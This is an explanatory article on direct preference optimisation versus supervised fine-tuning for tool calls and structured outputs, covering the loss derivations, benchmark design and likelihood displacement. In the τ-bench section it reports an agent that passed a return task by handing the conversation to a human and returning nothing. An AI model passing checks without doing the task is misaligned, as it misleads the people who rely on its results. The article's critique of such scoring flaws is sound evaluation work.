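# Direct preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning for structured and tool-use outputs

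## Structured outputs, tool calls and supervised fine-tuning

A structured output is text from a language model that must follow a fixed format so that a program can read it. Examples include a database query or a record in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. A schema formally describes the format, including its fields, their types and the values each may take. A tool call, or function call, is a structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. The software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, which lets the model look things up or change records in another system.

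Developers have two common ways to train a model to produce structured outputs and tool calls. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that can already write and trains it further on correct outputs, raising their probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. DPO usually comes after SFT, so the practical question is what DPO adds to a model already trained with SFT.

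### One weather request, four kinds of error

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in Oslo in Celsius. The assistant has a tool, `get_weather`, whose schema requires two fields: `city`, which is free text, and `unit`, which must be either `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. The right output is

`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}}`

A model can fail here in four ways.

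| Error | What the model writes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | The same call without its last brace | The program cannot read it |
| Schema violation | `"unit": "C"` | The JSON is fine, but the schema does not allow the value |
| Wrong tool or argument | `"unit": "fahrenheit"` | The tool runs and returns a number the user did not ask for |
| Unneeded call | A weather call after the user has only said thanks | The tool runs for nothing |

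A program can detect unparseable text and schema violations without referring to the user's request. Constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking tokens while the model writes, can prevent most of these errors without any training. The Fahrenheit call is harder to catch because it passes every format check and is wrong only in relation to the request. A call that is unneeded or made too early can also be perfectly well formed. If the user never named a city, for example, the model should ask for one instead of guessing Oslo. Such a guess does little harm in a weather lookup, but it can do serious harm with a tool that cancels orders.

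### The SFT loss

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output *y* for a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT takes a correct output and minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which turns into a sum over tokens:

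$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model has written the call up to the unit and gives `celsius`, the correct value, a probability of 0.6 and `fahrenheit` 0.3 (counting each as one token). `celsius` adds −ln 0.6, about 0.51, to the loss. A closing brace to which the model already gives 0.99 adds only 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the sum, so the updates are driven mainly by correct tokens to which the model still gives lower probabilities.

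A conversation with tools contains more than the model's own words. The training file has the tool descriptions, the user's request, the call, the weather service's reply (14 degrees, say) and the model's closing sentence, all in one long sequence *z*. The model will only ever have to write the call and the closing sentence. Developers therefore multiply each term by a mask *m*, which is 1 on the model's own tokens and 0 on everything else:

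$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

Without the mask, training would teach the model to predict "14" before the service had replied, and so to make up tool results. The masked tokens remain in the context, so the model still learns to read the "14" and report it.

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public collections of tool calls, computing the loss only on the assistant's turns. When the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, SFT beat the untuned model in all 18 cases. The smallest model's score rose from 66.0% to 85.6% on the xLAM collection.

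However, a model trained to imitate examples also reflects what those examples leave out. After the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on the Glaive dataset, its score on xLAM fell from 68.1% to 43.5%. The right answer contains no call in 73.3% of Glaive's examples, but in none of xLAM's. A model trained only on xLAM therefore gets plenty of practice in writing calls but none in answering without one.

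Training every weight in a model takes a lot of memory, and many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* sets how thin *B* and *A* are, and α scales the update they add to the original matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, *B* and *A* together hold about 262,000, under 2% of that, and only those change during training. LoRA doesn't change the loss function, so it works with both DPO and SFT.

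With a 4-billion-parameter model, Laskar and colleagues got better results from LoRA than from full fine-tuning, scoring 88.0% against 80.4% on xLAM, 30.4% against 22.8% on ToolACE (the third collection) and 47.6% against 44.1% on Glaive. Full fine-tuning left the model worse than untuned on ToolACE and Glaive. The researchers attribute LoRA's advantage to its preserving more of what the model could do before fine-tuning. They ran this comparison at one model size, with one learning rate for each method, so the result may not generalise.

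### Scoring an output

Parse rate, the share of outputs that a parser accepts, is the easiest score to compute, and it sometimes includes a schema check. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for tool use, reports a similar but separate format score, which gives a response one point if its blocks come in an accepted order with the right closing tags and line breaks, and zero otherwise. A model can get full marks for format and still use incorrect argument values, such as the wrong city, in every call.

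Exact match compares the output with a reference call. Laskar and colleagues count an example as correct only if the output reproduces every reference call, after normalising capitalisation and numbers written as text. For the reward in their reinforcement learning runs, they use a graded score that gives 0.2 for text that parses, 0.3 for the tool name and 0.5 for the arguments. The Fahrenheit call gets zero under exact match and 0.75 under the graded score, since one of its two arguments is right. The call with `"C"`, which the tool would have rejected, gets the same scores, so the graded score does not distinguish a schema violation from a wrong value.

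Execution accuracy is measured by running the output and comparing the result with the expected one. This suits database queries, where different queries can return the same rows. It suits the weather call less well, because the temperature changes from day to day. Task success measures whether the job was done by the end of the whole conversation, for example whether the right order is marked as cancelled in the database.

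These checks can't measure some qualities, such as whether a final answer makes good use of what the tools returned, so researchers have another model grade them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model-graded benchmark, LiveMCPBench, 23 times in the same configuration and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the model under test, which took a different path each time. Still, a three-point gain from a single run on such a benchmark is very weak evidence of improvement.

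Computed scores can mislead too. For example, a model that makes hardly any tool calls can get a high score for avoiding duplicates. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial tool use, combines three computed metrics with six that a model judges. The lowest-ranked model, Qwen-3.5-9B, got perfect marks for efficiency and for avoiding duplicate calls, but scored 0.109 out of 1 for choosing the right tools.

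### BFCL, StableToolBench and τ-bench

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the most common test of single calls. The model gets a question and function descriptions and must write the call. The checker parses the call into a syntax tree and compares argument names, types and values with the reference (*MAD-OPD*, 2026). Some prompts need several calls, and "irrelevance" prompts offer only functions that don't fit the question, so the right answer is no call.

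The current version of BFCL, V4, has 4,441 prompts in the groups that run offline, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). These include multi-turn conversations in which the tools connect to simulated systems. V4 also tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

An overall BFCL score mixes very different abilities. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyLLM* that Qwen3-1.7B scored 80.03% on the standard single-turn prompts and 16.88% on the multi-turn ones. Two 1.1-billion-parameter models could not write a correct Python, Java or JavaScript call but still scored about 20% on the single-turn part, because they passed the irrelevance prompts, which a model that can't produce a call passes by default.

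The multi-turn part contains 800 conversations, half of which include a turn where a needed function or value is missing and the model ought to ask for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips that turn. They paired 223 of these turns with complete versions of the same request and checked whether each model acted on the complete requests and held back on the incomplete ones. A model that always acted would score 50%. Of seven models, gpt-5.4 came first at 80.7%, but the official score on the same items put it sixth. When they added one line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in the quality of its decisions. A higher multi-turn score is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped a model from calling functions too early.

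Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 BFCL V4 verdicts, and the experts disagreed with 40. (They are promoting a rival benchmark, which is worth keeping in mind, but the skipped turn is a separate finding by other researchers.)

StableToolBench (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) covers longer tasks with many real web services. Its predecessor, ToolBench, called those services live, but they kept breaking, and only 44.4% of calls succeeded when Guo, Cheng and colleagues tested them. StableToolBench looks for a stored response first, then tries the real service, and has a language model imitate the service if both fail. It keeps the 765 of the original 1,100 tasks that a panel of models judged solvable, and uses GPT-4 Turbo to grade the answers.

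*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark with a simulator trained on about 95,000 real and synthetic request-response pairs. It also added a score for whether the final answer meets the request, given by a small trained grader that matched human annotators 88.3% of the time. Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *ParaTool* (2026). Its scores depend on model judgement at nearly every stage, so small differences between them are hard to trust.

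τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test must follow a written policy while it uses tools to read and change a database. The original had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, as *MUA-RL* (2025) sets out. The second version, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025 and added telecom support, where the customer has tools too. Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on March 18, 2026. It adds voice conversations and a banking domain with 698 documents, in which the agent often has to find out from the documents which tools exist. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* post says that success in banking depends on the right changes to the database, however convincing the conversation sounds.

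Many papers also report pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. *CAST* (2026) uses it for τ-bench. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at a task has only about a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

Checking the final database state is sensible, but it can reward an agent for doing nothing. In one τ² case that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the rubric didn't require the returns and the database hadn't changed.

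A flaw in τ-bench's scoring matters more for comparing training methods. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that τ-bench counts empty responses and malformed JSON as infrastructure errors. It retries them and, if they persist, drops those attempts from the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3 on airline tasks under that rule, but 28.7 when the same errors counted as failures. Under the original rule, a training method that turned broken JSON into readable but wrong calls would lower a model's score. τ-bench results for small models are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers used.

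### What correct examples leave out

In the earlier example, the model gives `celsius` a probability of 0.6 and `fahrenheit` 0.3. SFT on the correct call raises the probability of `celsius`, and the alternatives must fall because probabilities sum to one. The gradient pushes each alternative down in proportion to its current probability. SFT therefore makes `fahrenheit` less likely, but by the same rule it applies to every other alternative, including variants such as `Celsius` that a lenient tool would accept. The training data doesn't indicate that this model tends to choose `fahrenheit` by mistake, or that doing so is worse than capitalising a letter.

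The correct example also supplies every earlier token. When the model is trained to predict the unit, the tool name and city before it are always correct, so the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. More correct examples help, and enough of them may reduce the 0.3 to almost nothing, but SFT on correct outputs never shows the model its own likely mistake.

A preference pair includes both calls, with the Celsius call as the chosen output and the model's own Fahrenheit call as the rejected one. Cao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on financial tool use with SFT and then DPO. They found DPO more effective at suppressing failure modes, though the quality of the final answers remained a bottleneck.

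## What the DPO loss adds to imitation

DPO came out of work on chatbots, where the training signal was people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first uses those choices to train a separate reward model to score answers roughly as people would. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs can have the same optimum, with no reward model and no sampling during training.

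### From a preference to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It supposes that every output *y* for a prompt *x* has a hidden score, its reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The chance that an output *y_w* beats an output *y_l* depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

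Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-reward output an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

RLHF then looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model, π_ref:

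$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the outputs that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising it: the reward model is only accurate on outputs like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The setting β controls how strong the penalty is.

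This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β and collecting terms turns it into the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, minus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical, so that particular distribution is the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

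The optimal model's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled to sum to one. For the Oslo weather request, suppose the reference model gives the correct call a probability of 0.50, the Fahrenheit call 0.40 and a malformed call 0.10. If the correct call has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the optimal model gives the correct call a probability of 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 0.5.

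With three possible calls, the normaliser *Z* is easy to compute. A real model can write any sequence of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^150 sequences of 30 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, and the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference in terms of two language models. Putting the model under training, π_θ, in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

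$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin *m* is how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected outputs has grown relative to the reference model. Training normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so *m* starts at 0 and the loss at log 2, about 0.69. With a larger β, a smaller margin gives the same loss. For example, σ(β*m*) reaches 0.95 at a margin of about 29 when β is 0.1 and about 6 when β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

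The Bradley-Terry assumption suits people, who disagree with one another, better than it suits a verifier, because a program that checks units will reject the Fahrenheit call every time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if one output always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap. The optimum then gives the losing output zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer limits how far probability shifts between the two outputs. In practice training stops long before that point, so with verified pairs the number of training steps partly controls how far the model moves from the reference model, which β is supposed to control.

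### The DPO gradient and the SFT gradient

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-\beta m) \, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen output, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−β*m*) weights the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, falls towards 0 as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 if training shifts the margin in favour of the rejected output. The β in front scales the whole update. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that raised the probability of the chosen output and lowered that of the rejected one without this weighting, the model could degenerate into producing meaningless text.

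The SFT gradient for the same prompt has one term:

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

DPO therefore adds two things to imitation. It trains against a specific rejected output, and it applies a weight that changes during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists the same differences and notes that the weight applies to a whole response rather than to individual tokens. In the weather pair, the Celsius and Fahrenheit calls are identical up to the unit, so the terms for the tool name and the city cancel in the DPO loss, whereas SFT would also train on those tokens.

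The weight depends on how the model's probabilities for the two outputs have changed from the reference model's, so it doesn't show which output the model currently prefers. Suppose the reference model gives the correct call a probability of 0.50 and the wrong one 0.40 on one prompt, and 0.001 and 0.90 on another. Both pairs start training with a weight of 0.5, although the model already prefers the correct call in the first pair and strongly prefers the wrong call in the second.

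### Why the two gradients can point the same way

Chen and Yuille (2026) prove in *Agentic-DPO*, a paper on training agents one decision at a time, that the extra term need not send DPO in a different direction from supervised fine-tuning at the first step.

Their analysis uses logits, the raw scores that a model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. It simplifies the problem by treating each complete call as one option with its own logit. Let *q* be the distribution of correct calls, which puts all its probability on one call if there is a single right answer. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logits is then

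$$\nabla_z L_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

For DPO, suppose training has just begun and the rejected calls are random samples from the reference model. Every margin is zero, so every pair has the weight 0.5. Each pair pushes up the logit of its chosen call by β/2 and pushes down that of its rejected call by the same amount. Averaged over many pairs, the chosen calls follow *q* and the rejected calls follow π_ref, which gives

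$$\nabla_z L_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q)$$

This is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. In the weather example, 50% of the sampled "rejected" calls would be the correct call, and those pairs cancel out. Another 40% would have the wrong unit, and 10% would be malformed. The average push is therefore +0.5 on the correct call, −0.4 on the wrong unit and −0.1 on the malformed call, the same proportions as in SFT.

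The result doesn't depend on treating calls as single options. For any language model, the average of ∇ log π(*y*) over the model's own samples is zero, because its probabilities sum to one. The gradients from randomly sampled rejected outputs therefore average to zero at the start of training. They make individual updates noisier, but the average direction comes entirely from the chosen outputs.

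Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, extend the comparison beyond the first step. They keep the chosen outputs fixed and draw new rejected outputs from the current model throughout training. In this setup, when β is small, the DPO gradient is approximately the gradient of the SFT loss plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both ways on the same chosen responses from two collections of chat data. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, SFT scored 18.7 and DPO 19.0 with the first collection, and SFT scored 35.8 and DPO 37.6 with the second. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across five benchmarks, but usually by less than a point.

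Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. With the second collection, improving the chosen responses from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected responses moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5. None of these experiments used structured output, so they don't show that the choice of rejected call is unimportant. A poor chat response differs from a good one in most of its words, whereas a Fahrenheit call differs from the correct one in a single value.

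Anything DPO teaches beyond SFT on the same correct calls has to come from deliberately selected hard negatives, from what happens later in training, or from how the pairs are weighted. Sampling the model's own mistakes doesn't automatically create a difference. Suppose a developer discards the correct samples, and 80% of the rest have the wrong unit while 20% are malformed. The average push on the three calls (correct, wrong unit and malformed) is still proportional to that of SFT. The direction of the push changes if the developer always picks the most likely mistake, or discards calls that don't parse.

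### Three possible calls

The effect of selecting a hard negative can be calculated for the weather request. A fair comparison uses step sizes that raise the correct call's logit by exactly 1 under each method.

SFT lowers the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.8 for the call with the wrong unit and 0.2 for the malformed call. When the call with the wrong unit is the rejected one, DPO lowers its logit by 1 and leaves the malformed call's logit unchanged. The last row shows what would happen if the malformed call were the rejected one.

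| | Correct call | Wrong unit | Malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After SFT | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| After DPO against the wrong unit | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| After DPO against the malformed call | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

When the rejected response is a call with the wrong unit, DPO reduces wrong-unit calls more than SFT does, but reduces malformed calls less. Malformed calls still become less likely, because the correct call's logit has gone up and the probabilities must sum to one. This trade-off is good for a developer who uses constrained decoding, which already blocks most malformed calls. Without constrained decoding, DPO could leave more calls that fail to parse than SFT would.

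The gap between 0.11 and 0.09 is small because the wrong unit was already the main alternative, so SFT was pushing mostly against it. Rejecting the malformed call changes the result much more, and for the worse, because it uses the pair on an error that was already rare. This supports rejecting mistakes that the model is likely to make. Chen and Yuille prove that the first step with a selected hard negative still moves towards the correct call, though not in quite the same direction as SFT.

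The two methods differ more as training goes on, because SFT's push against the wrong unit weakens while DPO's stays almost as strong. After the step in the table, SFT's push has fallen with the wrong call's probability, from 0.40 to 0.11. DPO's push depends on the margin, which is now 2. With β at 0.1, that margin has lowered the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.45.

This persistence can remove a stubborn error, but it can also make the chosen output less likely. *InfoPO* (2025) describes the gradient for the rejected output becoming very large while the gradient for the chosen output shrinks, which can lower the chosen output's probability when the two share tokens. In the table, each call has its own logit, so training can't lower the correct call's logit by accident. A real network uses the same weights for every call, so it lacks this protection. Running DPO for too long is known to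 cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen output's probability falls while the margin still grows (Ren and Sutherland, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*).

The DPO loss allows the chosen output to become less likely during training. Yin, Ni and colleagues give an example with three outputs in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025). The chosen output starts with a probability of 0.3, the rejected one with 0.2, and a third, which appears in no pair, with 0.5. The DPO loss is zero if the rejected output ends at 0, the chosen one at 0.2 and the third at 0.8. The SFT loss is zero only when the chosen output reaches 1.

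Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough when a program can verify the right answer, and that DPO is worth adding when the best answer is unknown and might be better than any in the training data. Their experiments on six programming tasks fit this conclusion. SFT was more stable for correctness, security and avoiding badly structured code, while SFT followed by DPO did best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

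Most structured outputs are verifiable, so this is a serious argument against using DPO for them. Its weak point is that the theoretical part assumes the SFT loss reaches its minimum, where the correct output has a probability of 1. That may be nearly true for the training prompts, but developers care about new prompts, where a model trained only on correct calls can still give Fahrenheit the higher probability.

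The remaining difference is how SFT and DPO weight examples. If the model gives the correct call a probability of 0.50 on one prompt and 0.95 on another, SFT pushes up the correct logit ten times as hard on the first. With one preference pair for each prompt, DPO starts by pushing equally hard on both, so rare mistakes get far more weight than they would under SFT. This helps if the rare mistake cancels somebody's order, but it is wasteful if the mistake is a harmless variation that failed a strict check.

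The same calculation applies to methods that add the two losses, as Chen and Yuille do. They multiply the SFT loss by 0.5 and set β to 0.008. When the correct call has a probability of 0.50, SFT contributes a push of 0.25 to its logit and DPO only 0.004, before a further reduction that the paper applies to long outputs. At a probability of 0.99, SFT's contribution drops to 0.005 and the two are about equal. With settings like these, the preference term has little influence until the model has nearly learned the correct call, and then it mostly pushes against whatever mistake remains.

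### What the original experiments tested

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, none of which involved structured output: continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising Reddit posts, and answering single questions in a dialogue. The largest model had about 6 billion parameters.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on sentiment by sampling four continuations from GPT-2 Large for each of 25,000 review openings and using a sentiment classifier to pick the better one in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO got the highest reward for any given distance from the reference model. It beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO could use the classifier's true scores.

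GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the dialogue task, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the chosen answers in the dataset.

The summary experiment also included a direct comparison with imitation. Further SFT on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement over the model that had already been through SFT, while DPO on the pairs did. This looks inconsistent with the near-tie that Pan and colleagues found, but a formula in their paper suggests an explanation. If chosen and rejected outputs come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

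$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose 60% of the chosen summaries and 40% of the rejected ones are good, and the reference model writes good ones half the time. SFT on the chosen summaries can reach 60%. DPO with β = 0.5 squares the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies for both good and bad summaries, and reaches about 84%. It can do better than its chosen examples because comparing them with the rejected ones shows which kind of summary is better.

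The Reddit data's labellers compared summaries from a model much like the one being trained, so the summaries they chose were probably only a little better than those the trained model already wrote. Pan and colleagues used the best of five responses, which left more room for plain imitation to improve the model.

This advantage largely disappears with verified tool calls. If every chosen call is correct, SFT's upper limit is already 100%, which DPO can't exceed. The successes of 2023 are therefore weak evidence about structured output, unless the "correct" examples contain errors or the goal is a matter of degree, such as using fewer calls.

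### IPO, KTO and DPO-Positive

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they change the data, the training procedure, the constraint that keeps the model near its reference, or properties of the model such as a bias towards long answers. Three variants are useful to know for structured output.

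Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with (*m* − 1/(2τ))², where τ corresponds to β. This gives the margin a fixed target, so the loss does not reward widening the gap beyond it, even when a verifier always gives the same verdict. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that the target can be too small because it is added to the reference model's existing log-probability gap. If the reference model gave the correct call a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.90, reaching a target of 5 would still leave the wrong call about six times as likely.

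Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. It trains the model to move desirable outputs above a shared reference point and undesirable ones below it. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. A log of tool calls marked as passed or failed is enough for training, even if no prompt has both a good and a bad call.

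DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the chosen output is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model. Otherwise the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

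## Right and wrong outputs that differ by a few tokens

DPO is least dependable on the pairs that look most useful for structured output, in which a hard negative differs from the correct output by only a few tokens. The Fahrenheit call, for example, differs from the correct call only in the unit. Researchers have described two problems with training on such pairs. The correct output can lose probability along with the wrong one, and much of each update may go to brackets and field names instead of the value that matters. The evidence for the first problem is much stronger.

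### Likelihood displacement

DPO training can reduce its own loss while making the correct output less likely. Suppose it lowers the probability of the correct weather call from 0.50 to 0.30, and that of the call with the wrong unit from 0.40 to 0.02. The correct call keeps 60% of its probability and the wrong one keeps 5%, so the margin is log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.48. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.577. But the SFT loss on the correct call rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the total probability of all outputs other than these two calls rises from 10% to 68%.

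This can happen because the two calls share their opening. Suppose every other output diverges from them before the unit. The original model reached the unit with probability 0.90 and, once there, chose Celsius 56% of the time. The trained model chooses Celsius 94% of the time once there, but it reaches the unit with a probability of only 0.32, so it is much less likely to write a weather call for Oslo at all. A fall in the probability of the shared opening lowers both calls' log-probabilities equally, so it leaves the margin unchanged.

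Constrained decoding could hide some of this damage. If the software forces the model to call `get_weather` for Oslo, the model chooses only the unit. Normally, it also decides whether to call a tool and which one to use.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while the probability of variants such as "yes" rose. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

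Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A switch from "Yes" to "yes" is benign in a chat but an error in a field whose schema accepts only `Yes`, although constrained decoding could block it. Structured tasks also have few other correct outputs to which the lost probability could go. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier papers found that DPO tends to reduce performance.

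The effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected outputs towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fell sharply on test data, so the effect is not limited to the training examples.

### Why the correct output falls

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the fall through the gradients of the two outputs. Let *g_w* be the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability and *g_l* that of the rejected output's. A small DPO step changes the chosen output's log-probability by approximately

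$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

where *C* combines the step size, β and the weight of the pair. The squared length of *g_w* is the effect of pushing the chosen output up. The inner product is the side effect of pushing the rejected output down, which arises because both outputs depend on the same weights. If the inner product is larger, the chosen output loses probability.

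For example, suppose *g_w* has length 1, *g_l* has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Their inner product is 1.5, so the chosen output's log-probability falls by 0.5*C* and the rejected output's falls by 7.5*C*. The margin grows even though both outputs become less likely.

Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected output often had the larger gradient. A likely reason is that improbable tokens have larger gradients than probable ones, so each step that makes the rejected output less probable also tends to increase its gradient. They also proved, in simplified settings, that the inner product of the two outputs' gradients grows as the outputs share more tokens.

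That seems to make near-identical pairs the most dangerous. Yuan and colleagues report that the DPO-Positive paper, by Pal and colleagues, had already observed the fall when pairs had a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one output into the other. Razin and colleagues tested edit distance as a predictor and found that it didn't work. They ranked pairs from chat datasets by similarity, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. Edit distance did not predict which groups would suffer displacement, but a measure based on the model's hidden states did:

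$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A model computes its next-token probabilities from vectors called hidden states. *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected outputs, respectively. The higher a group's CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity), the more probability its chosen outputs lost, while chosen outputs in low-scoring groups gained probability.

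This doesn't show that near-identical tool calls are safe, because chat datasets probably contain few pairs that differ in a single value. Razin and colleagues' theory of one-token answers predicts that the chosen token does worse when the vector the model uses to score it resembles the rejected token's vector. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both temperature units, so their vectors are probably similar. Hard negatives are plausible values of the same kind by design, so the theory suggests they are risky, though Razin and colleagues didn't test it on tool calls.

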